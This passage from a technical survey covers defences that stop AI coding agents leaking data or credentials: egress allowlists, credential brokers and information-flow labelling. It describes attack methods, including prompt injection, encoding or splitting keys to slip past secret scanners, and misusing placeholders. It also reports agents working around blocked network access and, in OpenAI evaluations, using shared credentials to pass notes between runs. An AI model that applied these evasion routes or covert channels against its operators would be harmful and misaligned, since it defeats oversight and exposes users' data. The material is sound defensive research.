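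Agents often found another way to get what they needed. The benchmark's own solutions used 21 domains that were not on the allowlist, but an approved site offered an equivalent in every case except the Hugging Face file. The search took effort, with runs that hit the allowlist averaging 10.5 blocked connections, compared with 1.4 blocked operations for runs that hit a privilege limit. The researchers also repeated two tasks 100 times under the loosest and strictest policies. The median cost roughly tripled under the strictest policy, almost entirely because agents rebuilt blocked tools from source code or looked for substitute data.

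The proxy gave these agents only a standard "forbidden" error. An explanation might have saved some of the repeated attempts.

The results come from one benchmark, with too few trials to compare similarly performing models reliably. The list of allowed destinations is also broad. Davidovich and colleagues adapted it from the default for Claude Code on the web, and it includes gist.github.com, every subdomain of amazonaws.com, and monitoring services such as Sentry and Datadog, which collect data for many customers. When the policy blocked a model's usual source on Hugging Face, the researchers' own solution downloaded identical files from an Amazon storage address. Their study measures how much the policy reduces task completion, not how well it protects data. A policy as narrow as the one for the company's GitHub repository would block more routes for exfiltration, but would probably make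 more tasks fail on a benchmark this varied.

### Letting a model judge each request

An operator writes a fixed policy before knowing what a task will require. Joos and Pradel's system, AgentBouncer, instead uses a language model to decide during the task what to allow. AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. For web traffic, its proxy supplies each request's method, full address and body.

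AgentBouncer first checks 60 standing permissions and its earlier decisions in the same run, because asking a model about every system call would take about 25 hours per task. If none applies, the model receives the user's task, the agent's stated reason for the tool call, the tool call itself and the request. The model refuses any request it judges unsafe. The less necessary a request seems, the more certain the model has to be that it is safe. The model made about eight of the 28,167 decisions in an average task.

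The researchers tested 85 harmful goals, such as stealing files or overwriting credentials. They delivered each in four ways: through injected text, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned repository. That produced 340 attacks on an agent that was also trying to fix a real software bug.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
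| AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool, in which a model checks each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel, in which a model reviews actions after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer with standing permissions only | 0% | 8.2% |

The last row shows why a fixed policy is hard to write for open-ended work. The policy stopped every attack, but the agent could hardly fix anything, mainly because the standing permissions did not let it save changes to the code. The result is therefore weak evidence about network allowlists.

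AgentSentinel failed to prevent some attacks because it stopped the program only after the harm was done, much as OpenClaw's warning came after Lasso had the settings file. AgentBouncer refuses a request before it takes effect. In one attack, a script read a configuration file and tried to send it to an unfamiliar monitoring service. The model usually allowed the script to read the file, which was harmless in itself, but refused the upload every time. In two of 100 network attacks, the model classified the connection to the attacker as safe.

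Most of the 36 successful attacks were small steps that did not look harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Another five wrote malicious code to a file that runs at startup. The model's input included which file the program would change, but not what the program would write there.

These results are less informative about approved channels, because the tests checked whether data reached a server run by the researchers. An upload to a stranger's repository on GitHub would look much more like ordinary work. AgentBouncer's memory of earlier decisions could also help an attacker. After allowing one page, the model may approve every read request under the same part of a site, so a later request with stolen data in its address could pass without review. The model also reads the user's task, which may contain injected text. Attacks that put instructions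 there succeeded 14.1% of the time, twice as often as the others.

The protection added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task, which otherwise took about a minute on average. The delay matters little when an agent is working unattended, but a person waiting for an answer would notice it.

### Confining an agent that is already compromised

Commey assumes that the attacker controls the agent completely, so he does not rely on a model's judgment. He argues that many attacks on coding agents succeed because a check approves a name and the computer then acts on a different object. For example, a file called config.txt may be a link to the file that holds the passwords. His system identifies the object a request will affect, decides whether to allow the request based on that object, and confirms that it is acting on the same one.

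The agent runs in a sandbox without network access and can communicate only with a broker, a separate program that opens files, starts other programs and makes web requests for it. The broker can allow a request, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. The reviewer sees the actual object the request would reach, so if config.txt were a link to the password file, a request to read it would appear as a request to read the password file.

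Commey wrote 74 attacks, including re-creations of ten published incidents. An allowlist of tools let 66 succeed. Adding a command sandbox modelled on current products reduced that to 56. His system let two succeed and held 14 for review. A request that did no work took a median of about four milliseconds to go through the broker. The system completed 43 of 46 individual operations but only four of seven longer workflows, partly because it does not let programs start other programs.

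Both successful attacks sent an access key to an approved address, one by encoding the key and the other by sending it in two halves. The search for secrets recognised neither form. Commey accepts that his system "controls where data can go, not what it encodes". He suggests either tracking sensitive data from the moment the agent reads it or never giving one agent both a secret and a way to send data out.

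Commey achieved part of this result by removing channels that coding agents normally use. The programs that the broker starts have no network access, so git cannot download or upload code and a package manager cannot fetch a library. The agent has to make any web request through the broker. The experiment therefore does not show how well the design would protect an agent with ordinary access to a package registry and a code host. The broker also identifies a destination by host and port, but by his own reasoning a host is only a name, and what matters is often the account behind it.

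The attacks were scripts that Commey wrote himself for one small project on a Mac. While preparing them and reviewing his code, he found eight flaws in his system. Seven were the kind of mismatch between name and object that he had designed the system to prevent. He fixed all eight, but filters whose makers have checked them less carefully probably contain similar errors.

### Required controls

Operators who don't want to design a policy from nothing can start from a published list. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

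- Block network access except to known-good destinations.
- Block writing to files outside the project folder.
- Block all changes to the agent's configuration files, even if the user approves them.

NVIDIA also recommends preventing the agent from reading files outside the project, keeping secrets away from it, running the sandbox in a virtual machine, and asking for approval each time an action would break the isolation rules. For the network, it suggests a narrow allowlist, a prompt to the user for anything else, and a company-wide blocklist that employees cannot override.

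Davidovich and colleagues based their strictest policy on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls for information systems. Several controls in the 2020 edition they used apply directly to agentic AI, though it was not written as guidance on the subject. Its section on boundary protection covers refusing traffic by default and routing it through a proxy, which matches NVIDIA's first requirement. Other controls cover least privilege and the flow of information between parts of a system. NVIDIA is more specific about agents, naming instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and the settings that start connectors, which the more general NIST catalogue does not single out.

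Neither baseline does much to limit what an agent can read. NVIDIA recommends limits on reading but doesn't require them, and the policy that Davidovich and colleagues derived from the NIST catalogue lets the agent read files throughout the system. Lasso's attacks on NVIDIA's own NemoClaw used only permitted connections, although NVIDIA claims that blocking arbitrary sites prevents exfiltration "without additional exploits". An operator who adopted only NVIDIA's three mandatory controls could still lose every credential the agent can read through one broad allowlist entry for GitHub. Where data theft is the main concern, NVIDIA's recommendations to limit reading and keep secrets away from the agent should be mandatory.

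## Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

To keep secrets away from an agent, an operator first has to find every copy, and there are often more than anyone remembers. Command-line tools save login tokens in the user's home folder so people don't have to log in each time. The shell keeps a history of typed commands, including any that contained a password. Many projects have a settings file, usually named .env, that lists the keys the program needs. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found keys in many places, including shell start-up files, .env files in the agents' working folders, and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

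Other credentials are never stored in a file. Environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts, often contain keys. On a cloud machine, the metadata service may give credentials to any program that requests them. A browser agent has access to whatever sites its user has logged in to. Users also paste keys into the chat. Each pasted key can end up in the conversation history, logs, saved memories and generated code, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*.

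Security guides have long recommended storing secrets in environment variables to keep them off the disk, and many tools look for their keys there. GitHub's command-line tool, for example, reads its token from one. This is reasonable when only the operator's own code runs in the sandbox, but an agent that can run commands can print its environment variables, and so can a package it installs.

Hiding the best-known credential files gives only partial protection. In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) tested a sandbox modelled on those in Claude Code and Codex. The sandbox blocked six of ten attempts to read credentials, but the four it missed included reads of the files where npm and git save logins.

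### What NVIDIA's red team found

In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* described six months of tests by the company's AI Red Team on agents ranging from coding tools to always-on assistants. The same four failures kept recurring:

- The agent answered people who should not have had access to it.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outbound connections.
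- It could read secrets in plain text.

These failures made each other worse. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but took requests from anyone on the internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent, and could often copy them and use them elsewhere. Some operators had a second model review each command, but these reviewers tend to accept routine development work such as running tests or installing packages, either of which can execute an attacker's code.

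Strict egress rules slowed the testers down because they had to do everything by persuading the agent. They still obtained secrets through the chat window, using a series of requests to get agents to reveal keys from the agents' environments. The conversation was an approved channel, and an egress filter would not normally block an agent's reply to its user.

NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a dedicated secrets manager, releasing them only to the processes that need them, and never putting them in the agent's context or environment. This advice does not depend on OpenShell, NVIDIA's own sandbox software, which it also recommends. NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or how many had each flaw, so its account doesn't show how common the flaws it found are.

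### How credential injection works

An agent without credentials still has to log in to services. In credential injection, a broker, a program outside the sandbox, holds the real credential and adds it to the agent's requests. NVIDIA's *Providers* documents how OpenShell does this. Suppose a coding agent needs to read an issue in a private GitHub repository:

1. When the sandbox starts, OpenShell puts a placeholder, a meaningless string, in the environment variable where GitHub's tools expect a token.
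2. The tool adds the placeholder to its request as if it were a real token.
3. OpenShell's proxy decrypts the request and checks whether the policy allows this program to contact GitHub. The policy can also limit the method and path.
4. If the request is allowed, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
5. GitHub returns the issue, and the proxy passes the response back unchanged.

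The proxy refuses any request containing a placeholder that it can't match to a credential. If an operator exempts a site from decryption, the proxy can't find the placeholder, so the site receives the placeholder instead of the credential and the login fails. The proxy doesn't alter cookies, so this method doesn't cover a browser agent that relies on its user's logged-in sessions.

Other designs don't use a placeholder. In *Caging the Agents*, the agent sends its request to a companion container, which adds the key, restricts destinations, and limits the number and size of requests. In Corvic Security Vault, the product that Kenney and colleagues tested, the agent's code receives only the names of the connectors it may use, and the platform adds each connector's credential.

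A broker also makes its checks harder to bypass. If the sandbox contains a real key, a program that gets around the proxy can still log in. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that supplies a secret only after authorising the call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no credential to log in with.

Substitution does not work for every kind of login. With SSH, a common way to control remote machines, the client proves it holds a private key without sending it, so a proxy has nothing to replace. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that carries out the SSH action itself and gives the agent only permission to request particular actions. Jin and colleagues built a prototype and planned an evaluation covering prompt injection and SSH abuse.

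### What a stolen placeholder is worth

A placeholder copied to another computer is useless, because GitHub doesn't recognise it. But a malicious install script inside the sandbox can use the placeholder just as the agent does. The attacker can then use the credential, within the broker's rules, for as long as the script runs.

A broker can also leak the real credential by adding it to a request for the wrong site. To prevent this, it has to send each credential only to the service that issued it. NVIDIA's *Providers v2*, whose sample logs date from May 2026, lists this restriction among the features OpenShell still lacked. An operator could specify which sites and programs go with a credential, but this affected only the network policy, not which requests received the credential. A GitHub placeholder sent to a different approved site might therefore have arrived as a working GitHub token.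 Until NVIDIA adds the restriction, operators have to rely on a narrow allowlist to protect credentials as well as data.

A credential restricted to GitHub's domain would still let an agent publish private code in a public gist. Aegis OS, which Zhao built, therefore also restricts each secret to particular methods and paths. It converts each path to a standard form before checking it, so an agent cannot disguise a forbidden path as a permitted one. Jin and colleagues also tie each permission to a session, to stop an attacker from recording a request and reusing it later.

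### Four designs and a vault

Brokers differ in what they leave with the agent and what they check. Cowork relies on the host's password store and session tokens. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) describes OpenShell's separate route for requests to AI models. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes SplitBench, a framework for grading coding agents that sends the agent's model requests through a relay. The table compares these three with Aegis OS and Corvic's vault.

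| Design | What the agent holds | What the broker enforces | Reported test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork | A session token with limited rights | Requests to Anthropic must carry that token | None of the credential storage |
| OpenShell's model route | No real model key | Replaces any key the agent supplies with the operator's | None |
| SplitBench's relay | No model key | Forwards only requests for model output by default | Code review only |
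| Aegis OS | A placeholder | Domain, method, path and a search for secrets | None of 80 attacks succeeded |
| Corvic Security Vault | The name of a connector | Adds the credential only for the connector's own service | All 16 checks passed |

Of the five, only Cowork puts a working credential in the sandbox. Anthropic says its servers cannot recognise requests from Cowork, so someone who stole a session token might be able to use it from another computer until it expired or Anthropic revoked it. The token would give them only the session's limited rights.

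OpenShell's model route would have stopped the attack on Cowork, in which the attacker supplied a key. The router replaces the agent's key with the operator's, so an upload would go to the operator's account. The route protects only the key for the AI model, but other services still rely on placeholders. NVIDIA claims on a promotional page that OpenShell "eliminates" the threat of key theft, which goes further than the page's evidence.

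By default, the SplitBench relay blocks two less obvious routes out of the sandbox. A model provider's service often includes file storage, where one agent could leave data for another that uses the same account. It may also offer web search, whose traffic starts from the provider's servers and so never passes through the sandbox's proxy.

Houlamy and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 attack their framework, and none of its 307 completed attempts exploited a flaw in SplitBench. But the model was instructed not to attack the relay or the proxy, because its safeguards otherwise stopped it from working. The researchers reviewed the relay's code separately. Their results are good evidence about the grading system but little evidence of how well the relay would withstand an attack.

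Zhao tested Aegis OS more directly. Zhao tried to read credential files in ten attacks, to send a token to unapproved sites or connect without the proxy in another ten, and to misuse a token or send secrets through approved sites in ten more. All 30 failed. When Zhao turned off the checks that tie secrets to their permitted uses and scan requests for secrets, all ten attacks through approved sites succeeded.

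Zhao wrote each group of attacks to test a particular defence, so the results show that the defences work as designed, but not that they would stop a resourceful attacker. In some early Linux tests, the attacks failed only because a configuration error had hidden every workspace from the sandbox and nothing could run properly. Zhao found and fixed the error.

Kenney and colleagues guarded against that mistake by checking that a legitimate request succeeded. In their test on 27 September 2026, the agent's code logged in to GitHub without holding a token. They found no credentials in its 20 environment variables or in 12 common file locations. When the code contacted three sites that repeat whatever they receive, no credential appeared in the responses. Two cloud metadata services did not respond.

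The researchers work for Corvic, and they used only two connectors. The second, for an economic data service, failed to log in because it put the key in a header, but the service required it in the web address. The failure did not expose the key, but it shows that a vault still has to be configured for the way each service accepts credentials.

### What injection leaves exposed

An agent can misuse a credential that it never sees. Kenney and colleagues rated the danger of eight threats before and after adding a vault, on a scale up to 25. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the rating for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because the broker would add the credential to any request its rules allowed, including a harmful one. In Invariant's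 GitHub demonstration, for example, the attacker needed only the connector's access, not its token.

A service can also send the credential back to the agent. If an approved service includes the request's headers in an error message, the agent receives the real key, because OpenShell's proxy does not change responses. The tests of Corvic's vault don't rule this out, because the three sites that repeated requests were unrelated to the connectors, so the vault had no reason to add a credential. The agent can also receive a key by asking the service to create a new one. A broker can reduce both risks by removing known credentials from responses and refusing operations that create new ones.

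Credential injection protects only credentials, not other files. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, it could have left no cloud keys in the sandbox for Claude to send. But if the same prompt had asked for a customer list in the project folder, a broker for cloud keys would not have protected the list. Zhao concedes a similar gap in Aegis OS. An agent with permission to write issues can put private source code in one, and the system's search for secrets looks only for keys and tokens.

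The broker is also a valuable target because it holds everyone's credentials in one place. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets users had stored for Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised them to replace their keys. Kenney and colleagues cite the case as a reason to plan how to revoke credentials, but note that it is not evidence that anyone misused the secrets.

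### Scope, lifetime and revocation

If an agent or attacker can still use a credential, narrow scope limits the damage. A credential that only allows reading one repository can't be used to delete code or open other projects, whether an attacker has copied it or an agent is misusing it through a broker. Narrow scope also reduces how many files an agent can fetch, but it doesn't protect files already in the sandbox.

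Giving credentials a short lifetime helps mainly when one has left the broker, either because it was stolen or because a service echoed it. It does less to limit misuse inside the sandbox, because a broker normally replaces an expired token with a new one. OpenShell can keep a long-lived credential at its gateway and use it to obtain short-lived access tokens. This works only if the long-lived credential stays at the gateway. NVIDIA's red team found OAuth refresh tokens within agents' reach, and anyone who steals one can keep obtaining new access tokens.

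Revoking an agent's credential limits the damage from theft or misuse once somebody notices it, but cannot recover data that has already left. Operators can act sooner if, as in Cowork, revoking the credential doesn't interrupt the user's other work.

Changing a credential at the broker does not revoke it. According to NVIDIA, a new model key reaches OpenShell's running sandboxes within about five seconds, but a thief who already has the old key can still use it until the operator cancels it with the model provider. Removing a service from a running sandbox also leaves placeholders in programs that have already started. Deleting the sandbox removes those placeholders.

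### Whose identity the agent uses

Separate revocation raises the question of whether an agent should have its own identity or act as its user. Anthropic has answered this for Cowork sessions but has not settled it for agents that work across several platforms, where it expects some blend of the two.

An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than its user, and the services it contacts can record its actions separately from the user's. But if many people share the agent, someone with little access can ask it to do things they could not do themselves. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like the agents that NVIDIA's testers reached over the internal network. NVIDIA recommends matching the agent's permissions to those of whoever is using it.

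Acting as the user avoids that problem, but it can give the agent access to everything the user can reach, most of which a given task doesn't need. A sensible combination of the two approaches would allow a request only if both the agent and the user have permission. Kenney and colleagues suggest using separate identities for reading and writing, and having each user grant access individually instead of using a shared administrator's token.

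Sharing credentials between agents creates a separate risk. Houlamy and colleagues recount that, in the evaluations that led to OpenAI's July incident, agents used a package mirror's shared credentials to build a message board and pass notes between runs. Individual credentials without write access to shared storage would have prevented agents from using the mirror this way.

The broker also needs a reliable way to identify the agent making a request. If it trusted a name in the request, a compromised agent could use another agent's name. Aegis OS gives each sandbox its own connection to the proxy and, on Linux, a random token that the sandbox must present.

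### Two tokens compared

Suppose a developer can write to 40 private repositories. In one sandbox, the agent holds a copy of the developer's token, which is valid for a year. For another sandbox, a broker holds a token that expires after fifteen minutes and can only read one of those repositories and open pull requests there. At 6 pm on Friday, three minutes after the broker obtained its token, a malicious package runs in both sandboxes. The security team notices at 9 am on Monday.

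| | Stolen year-long token | Misused fifteen-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can use it | Any computer | Only through the broker |
| What the attacker can read | 40 repositories | One repository |
| What the attacker can change | Code in 40 repositories | Pull requests in one repository |
| Time before it stops working | 63 hours | 12 minutes, if the broker does not renew it |
| Effect of revoking it | Interrupts the developer's other work | Stops only the agent |

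The token's short lifetime doesn't protect the code in that repository from being copied, because a script could copy an ordinary repository in well under twelve minutes. The narrow scope protects the other 39 repositories. The short lifetime does more to prevent later harm, such as an attacker returning on Sunday to alter the code, but only if the broker stops renewing the token when the agent's task ends.

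The attacker also has to get the data out. A token stored in the sandbox is short enough to send out in a web address or a few DNS lookups, and the attacker can then use it to download all 40 repositories from another computer, where the sandbox's egress filter doesn't apply. The fifteen-minute token never enters the sandbox, so the script has to send the code through whatever routes the filter allows. A pull request in the private repository would show the code only to people who already have access.

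## Restricting outbound actions by where their data came from

It may be fine for an agent to post a bug report on a public GitHub project, but not a contract it read earlier. A filter that checks destinations and credentials treats the two alike, because both would be comments on the same approved page from the same account. The software around the agent has to track where the text came from to tell them apart.

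Information-flow control labels each piece of data by origin and sensitivity, passes the labels on when a program copies or combines the data (called taint tracking), and refuses any action that would send data where its label forbids. The idea is much older than AI agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, cites 1976 work by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning.

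### Labels and the outbound rule

A label needs two parts, one for secrecy and one for trust. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Microsoft, in which the secrecy part can be the set *S* of people allowed to read the data. The trust part, *t*, is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and data is untrusted if an attacker could have written it.

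When an agent combines data labelled (*S*₁, *t*₁) with data labelled (*S*₂, *t*₂), the result takes the stricter value of each part:

- Its permitted readers are *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂, the people on both lists.
- It is trusted only if *t*₁ and *t*₂ are both "trusted".

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two rules then apply to an outbound action. Let *R* be everyone who could read what the action sends, such as the recipients of an email.

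- **Secrecy:** the action may go ahead only if *R* ⊆ *S*, meaning that everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it.
- **Trust:** an action with real consequences may go ahead only if the data behind it is trusted.

Suppose an agent reads a price list that only Ana and Ben may see, then a public web page that anyone could have written, and then tries to post a comment on GitHub. The price list has the label ({Ana, Ben}, trusted) and the web page has the label (everyone, untrusted), so the comment gets the label ({Ana, Ben}, untrusted). If the comment is public, *R* is everyone, which is not a subset of {Ana, Ben}, so the secrecy rule blocks the comment. The trust rule also blocks it, because instructions on the web page may have prompted it.

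The table shows the outcome for other combinations, if the operator counts posting a comment as an action with consequences.

| What the agent has read | Label | Public comment | Comment only Ana and Ben can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | (everyone, trusted) | Allowed | Allowed |
| The web page | (everyone, untrusted) | Refused for trust | Refused for trust |
| The price list | ({Ana, Ben}, trusted) | Refused for secrecy | Allowed |
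| Both | ({Ana, Ben}, untrusted) | Refused for both | Refused for trust |

The rules apply whatever the comment contains. An attacker can't get around them by encoding the price list, though that would defeat a search for secrets. The rules also stop the agent from posting a harmless "Thanks".

The secrecy rule also covers cases where the user unknowingly passes on an attacker's request, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise. The trust rule would have allowed that request because it came from the user. The secrecy rule would have blocked the transfer, provided the labels followed the file, because the outside address was not among the credentials file's permitted readers. Costa and colleagues note that an operator could enforce only the trust rule and assume that any disclosure based on trusted input is intentional. In the phishing exercise, that policy would have allowed the credentials to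 be sent to the attacker.

### Why labels spread in a language model

In an ordinary program, the sum of two numbers depends only on those two numbers. A language model, however, processes the whole conversation before producing each word, so anything in the conversation may have influenced the output. The safe approach is to give every output the combined label of everything the model has read. Under this rule, once the agent reads one untrusted email, it cannot take any consequential action for the rest of the session, and once it reads one secret file, it cannot publish anything.

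Costa and colleagues measured the drawbacks of these restrictions with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. They compared a basic agent with their own system, FIDES, using GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
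|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules enforced | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, rules enforced | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, no rules enforced | 21 | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Enforcing the rules on the basic agent stopped every attack, but it also blocked most of the Slack tasks. It had little effect on travel tasks because many of them use tools that the rules allowed even after the agent had read untrusted text.

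One way to limit the spread of labels is to work out which messages influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone, so that it carries only their labels. The survey also lists two systems from 2026 with related aims. NeuroTaint follows labels through both models and ordinary code, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the details of a sensitive tool call. CaMeL and FIDES instead keep restricted data out of the conversation.

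### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the data

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads any untrusted text. The privileged model never sees that text or the quarantined model's answers, which it refers to by name.

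Separating the privileged model from the quarantined one doesn't stop an attacker from changing where data is sent. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can substitute a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there.

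CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), closes this gap with labels. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
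2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs to extract something from the notes.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. The address inherits the label of the notes.
4. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks the operator's policy. If the policy requires a trusted recipient and the address is not known to be safe, the interpreter asks the user.

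Because the program is written before either model reads the notes, text in the notes can't add a step to it. The text can still affect which of the program's branches runs, and it can corrupt values such as the address, which is why the policy check matters. The design can also keep the notes private from the company that hosts the privileged model, because the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

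According to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands later ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 67% of the runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5 when its policies were off, but 37.5% with either model when they were on. The banking tasks may be unusually hard for CaMeL, because several ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

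CaMeL is also much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026). Before using it, somebody must document the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen.

### FIDES: hiding only what would restrict the agent

FIDES doesn't fix the whole plan in advance. Its planning model chooses one step at a time and sees any result that would not tighten the conversation's label. FIDES stores other results in variables and shows the model only their names. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

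1. FIDES fetches the emails and hides their untrusted text in variables.
2. The planning model has a quarantined model check the emails for a meeting request, with only "yes" or "no" as possible answers.
3. The planning model reads the answer.
4. If it is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool unread.

The emails affect the plan by only one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. This still breaks a strict trust rule, so the operator has to make an exception for yes-or-no answers from untrusted text.

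The guarantee for secrets is called explicit secrecy. Suppose two versions of the agent's data differ only in their secrets and look identical to an outsider. Explicit secrecy requires that running the same series of tool calls on either version also produce results that look identical to the outsider, so those calls cannot copy a secret to a public place. But the outsider may still learn about secrets from which calls the agent makes. If an agent emails a supplier only when the bank balance is low, the email reveals that the balance is low. A stronger guarantee, non-interference, would also prevent these leaks, but Costa and colleagues reject it because it would effectively ban every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

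On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both had to follow the rules. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points. But with GPT-4o, FIDES completed only about half the tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent.

The absence of successful attacks should be interpreted with care. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator would not have a list of attacks to work from. The test shows that FIDES enforces correct labels well, but it gives little evidence about whether people would write correct ones. The researchers also hid data only when it was untrusted, and relied on the policy check to protect secrets.

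### Leaks in the tracking and later systems

CaMeL's guarantee has gaps because it doesn't track every way a program can reveal data. Garby and colleagues found that it misses information a program conveys by leaving something unchanged. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the marker never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the marker as secret, even though it now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside its tracking. A secret can affect whether the policy blocks an attempt, so repeated attempts could release the secret bit by bit. An attacker would probably struggle to get such a program written, since the model that writes it reads only the user's request.

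Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, that labels every value, and used a proof-checking program to verify its guarantees. They then used the language to write an agent called Randori, which first practises its plan on artificial data so that errors caused by real, untrusted data can't influence later versions of the plan. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs, twice CaMeL's rate with policies on.

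That comparison somewhat favours Randori, which enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies and lets its planning model approve certain untrusted data in advance. Without this advance approval, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. All these rates are quite uncertain because they come from only 16 different tasks.

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file, so they could prevent these attacks only by stopping the agent from paying any bill it finds there.

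In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the attacker needed a step that would never appear in a plan made beforehand. For example, a plan to summarize recent transactions would not include a payment. A good deal of the high scores on AgentDojo therefore comes from planning first, and the labels contribute less than they may seem to.

Two other recent systems check an agent's code before it runs, using the type systems of existing programming languages. TypeGuard, written in Haskell, blocked all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, but turning on its policies reduced the number of tasks it completed from 15 of 21 to 8. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. TACIT, which uses Scala, blocked all but one of 1,926 attacks.

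AgentDojo has no coding tasks, but *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) tested coding agents with CapScope, a harness that limits the agent's permissions. Instructions planted in AGENTS.md led to the attacker's action in 3 of 15 runs with CapScope, compared with 11 of 15 with the strongest alternative tested. CapScope does not try to keep data confidential, so this is evidence about unwanted actions, not leaks.

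### Never giving one agent all three abilities

Labeling data by its origin requires software that tracks every value. An operator can avoid this tracking by deciding in advance what each agent may do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper whose designs all deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest version. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

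- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

The rule adapts the lethal trifecta by expanding the third ability to include making changes. If a task needs all three abilities, Meta requires supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions.

Meta gives three examples. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it asks before booking anything and opens only web addresses from trusted sources. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely, but has no private data beyond the user's request. An internal coding agent can change production systems, so it reads only material written by people the company trusts. Most coding agents would not fit this last description, because they install packages written by strangers.

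The rule works like a label for the whole session, based on what the agent could read, whether or not it reads it. The rule is therefore easy to check before the agent starts, but it also blocks many harmless combinations. Meta lets an agent research a problem on the web and then switch to internal systems within the same session, if it loses the ability to communicate when it switches. The switch has to be one-way, because text from the web is still in the conversation and could influence the agent if it regained that ability.

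In *New prompt injection papers*, Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) objected to Meta treating the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent with no private data can still do harm if a stranger's instructions lead it to change things. He added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. His objection also applies to exfiltration, because an agent without secrets can leave instructions for one that has them, as OpenAI's first pipeline agent could.

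The limit to one session has a similar problem, because Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, but saved memories and files such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md can carry over from earlier sessions. An operator who relies on the rule should therefore treat files and memories that an earlier session could have altered as untrusted input.

Meta says the rule does not replace ordinary precautions such as limiting permissions, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

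### Splitting secrets and network access between agents

Two agents can split a task that needs both private files and the web. One works on a company's code without network access, and the other searches the web without access to the code. Neither can exfiltrate the code alone, so security depends on what passes between them.

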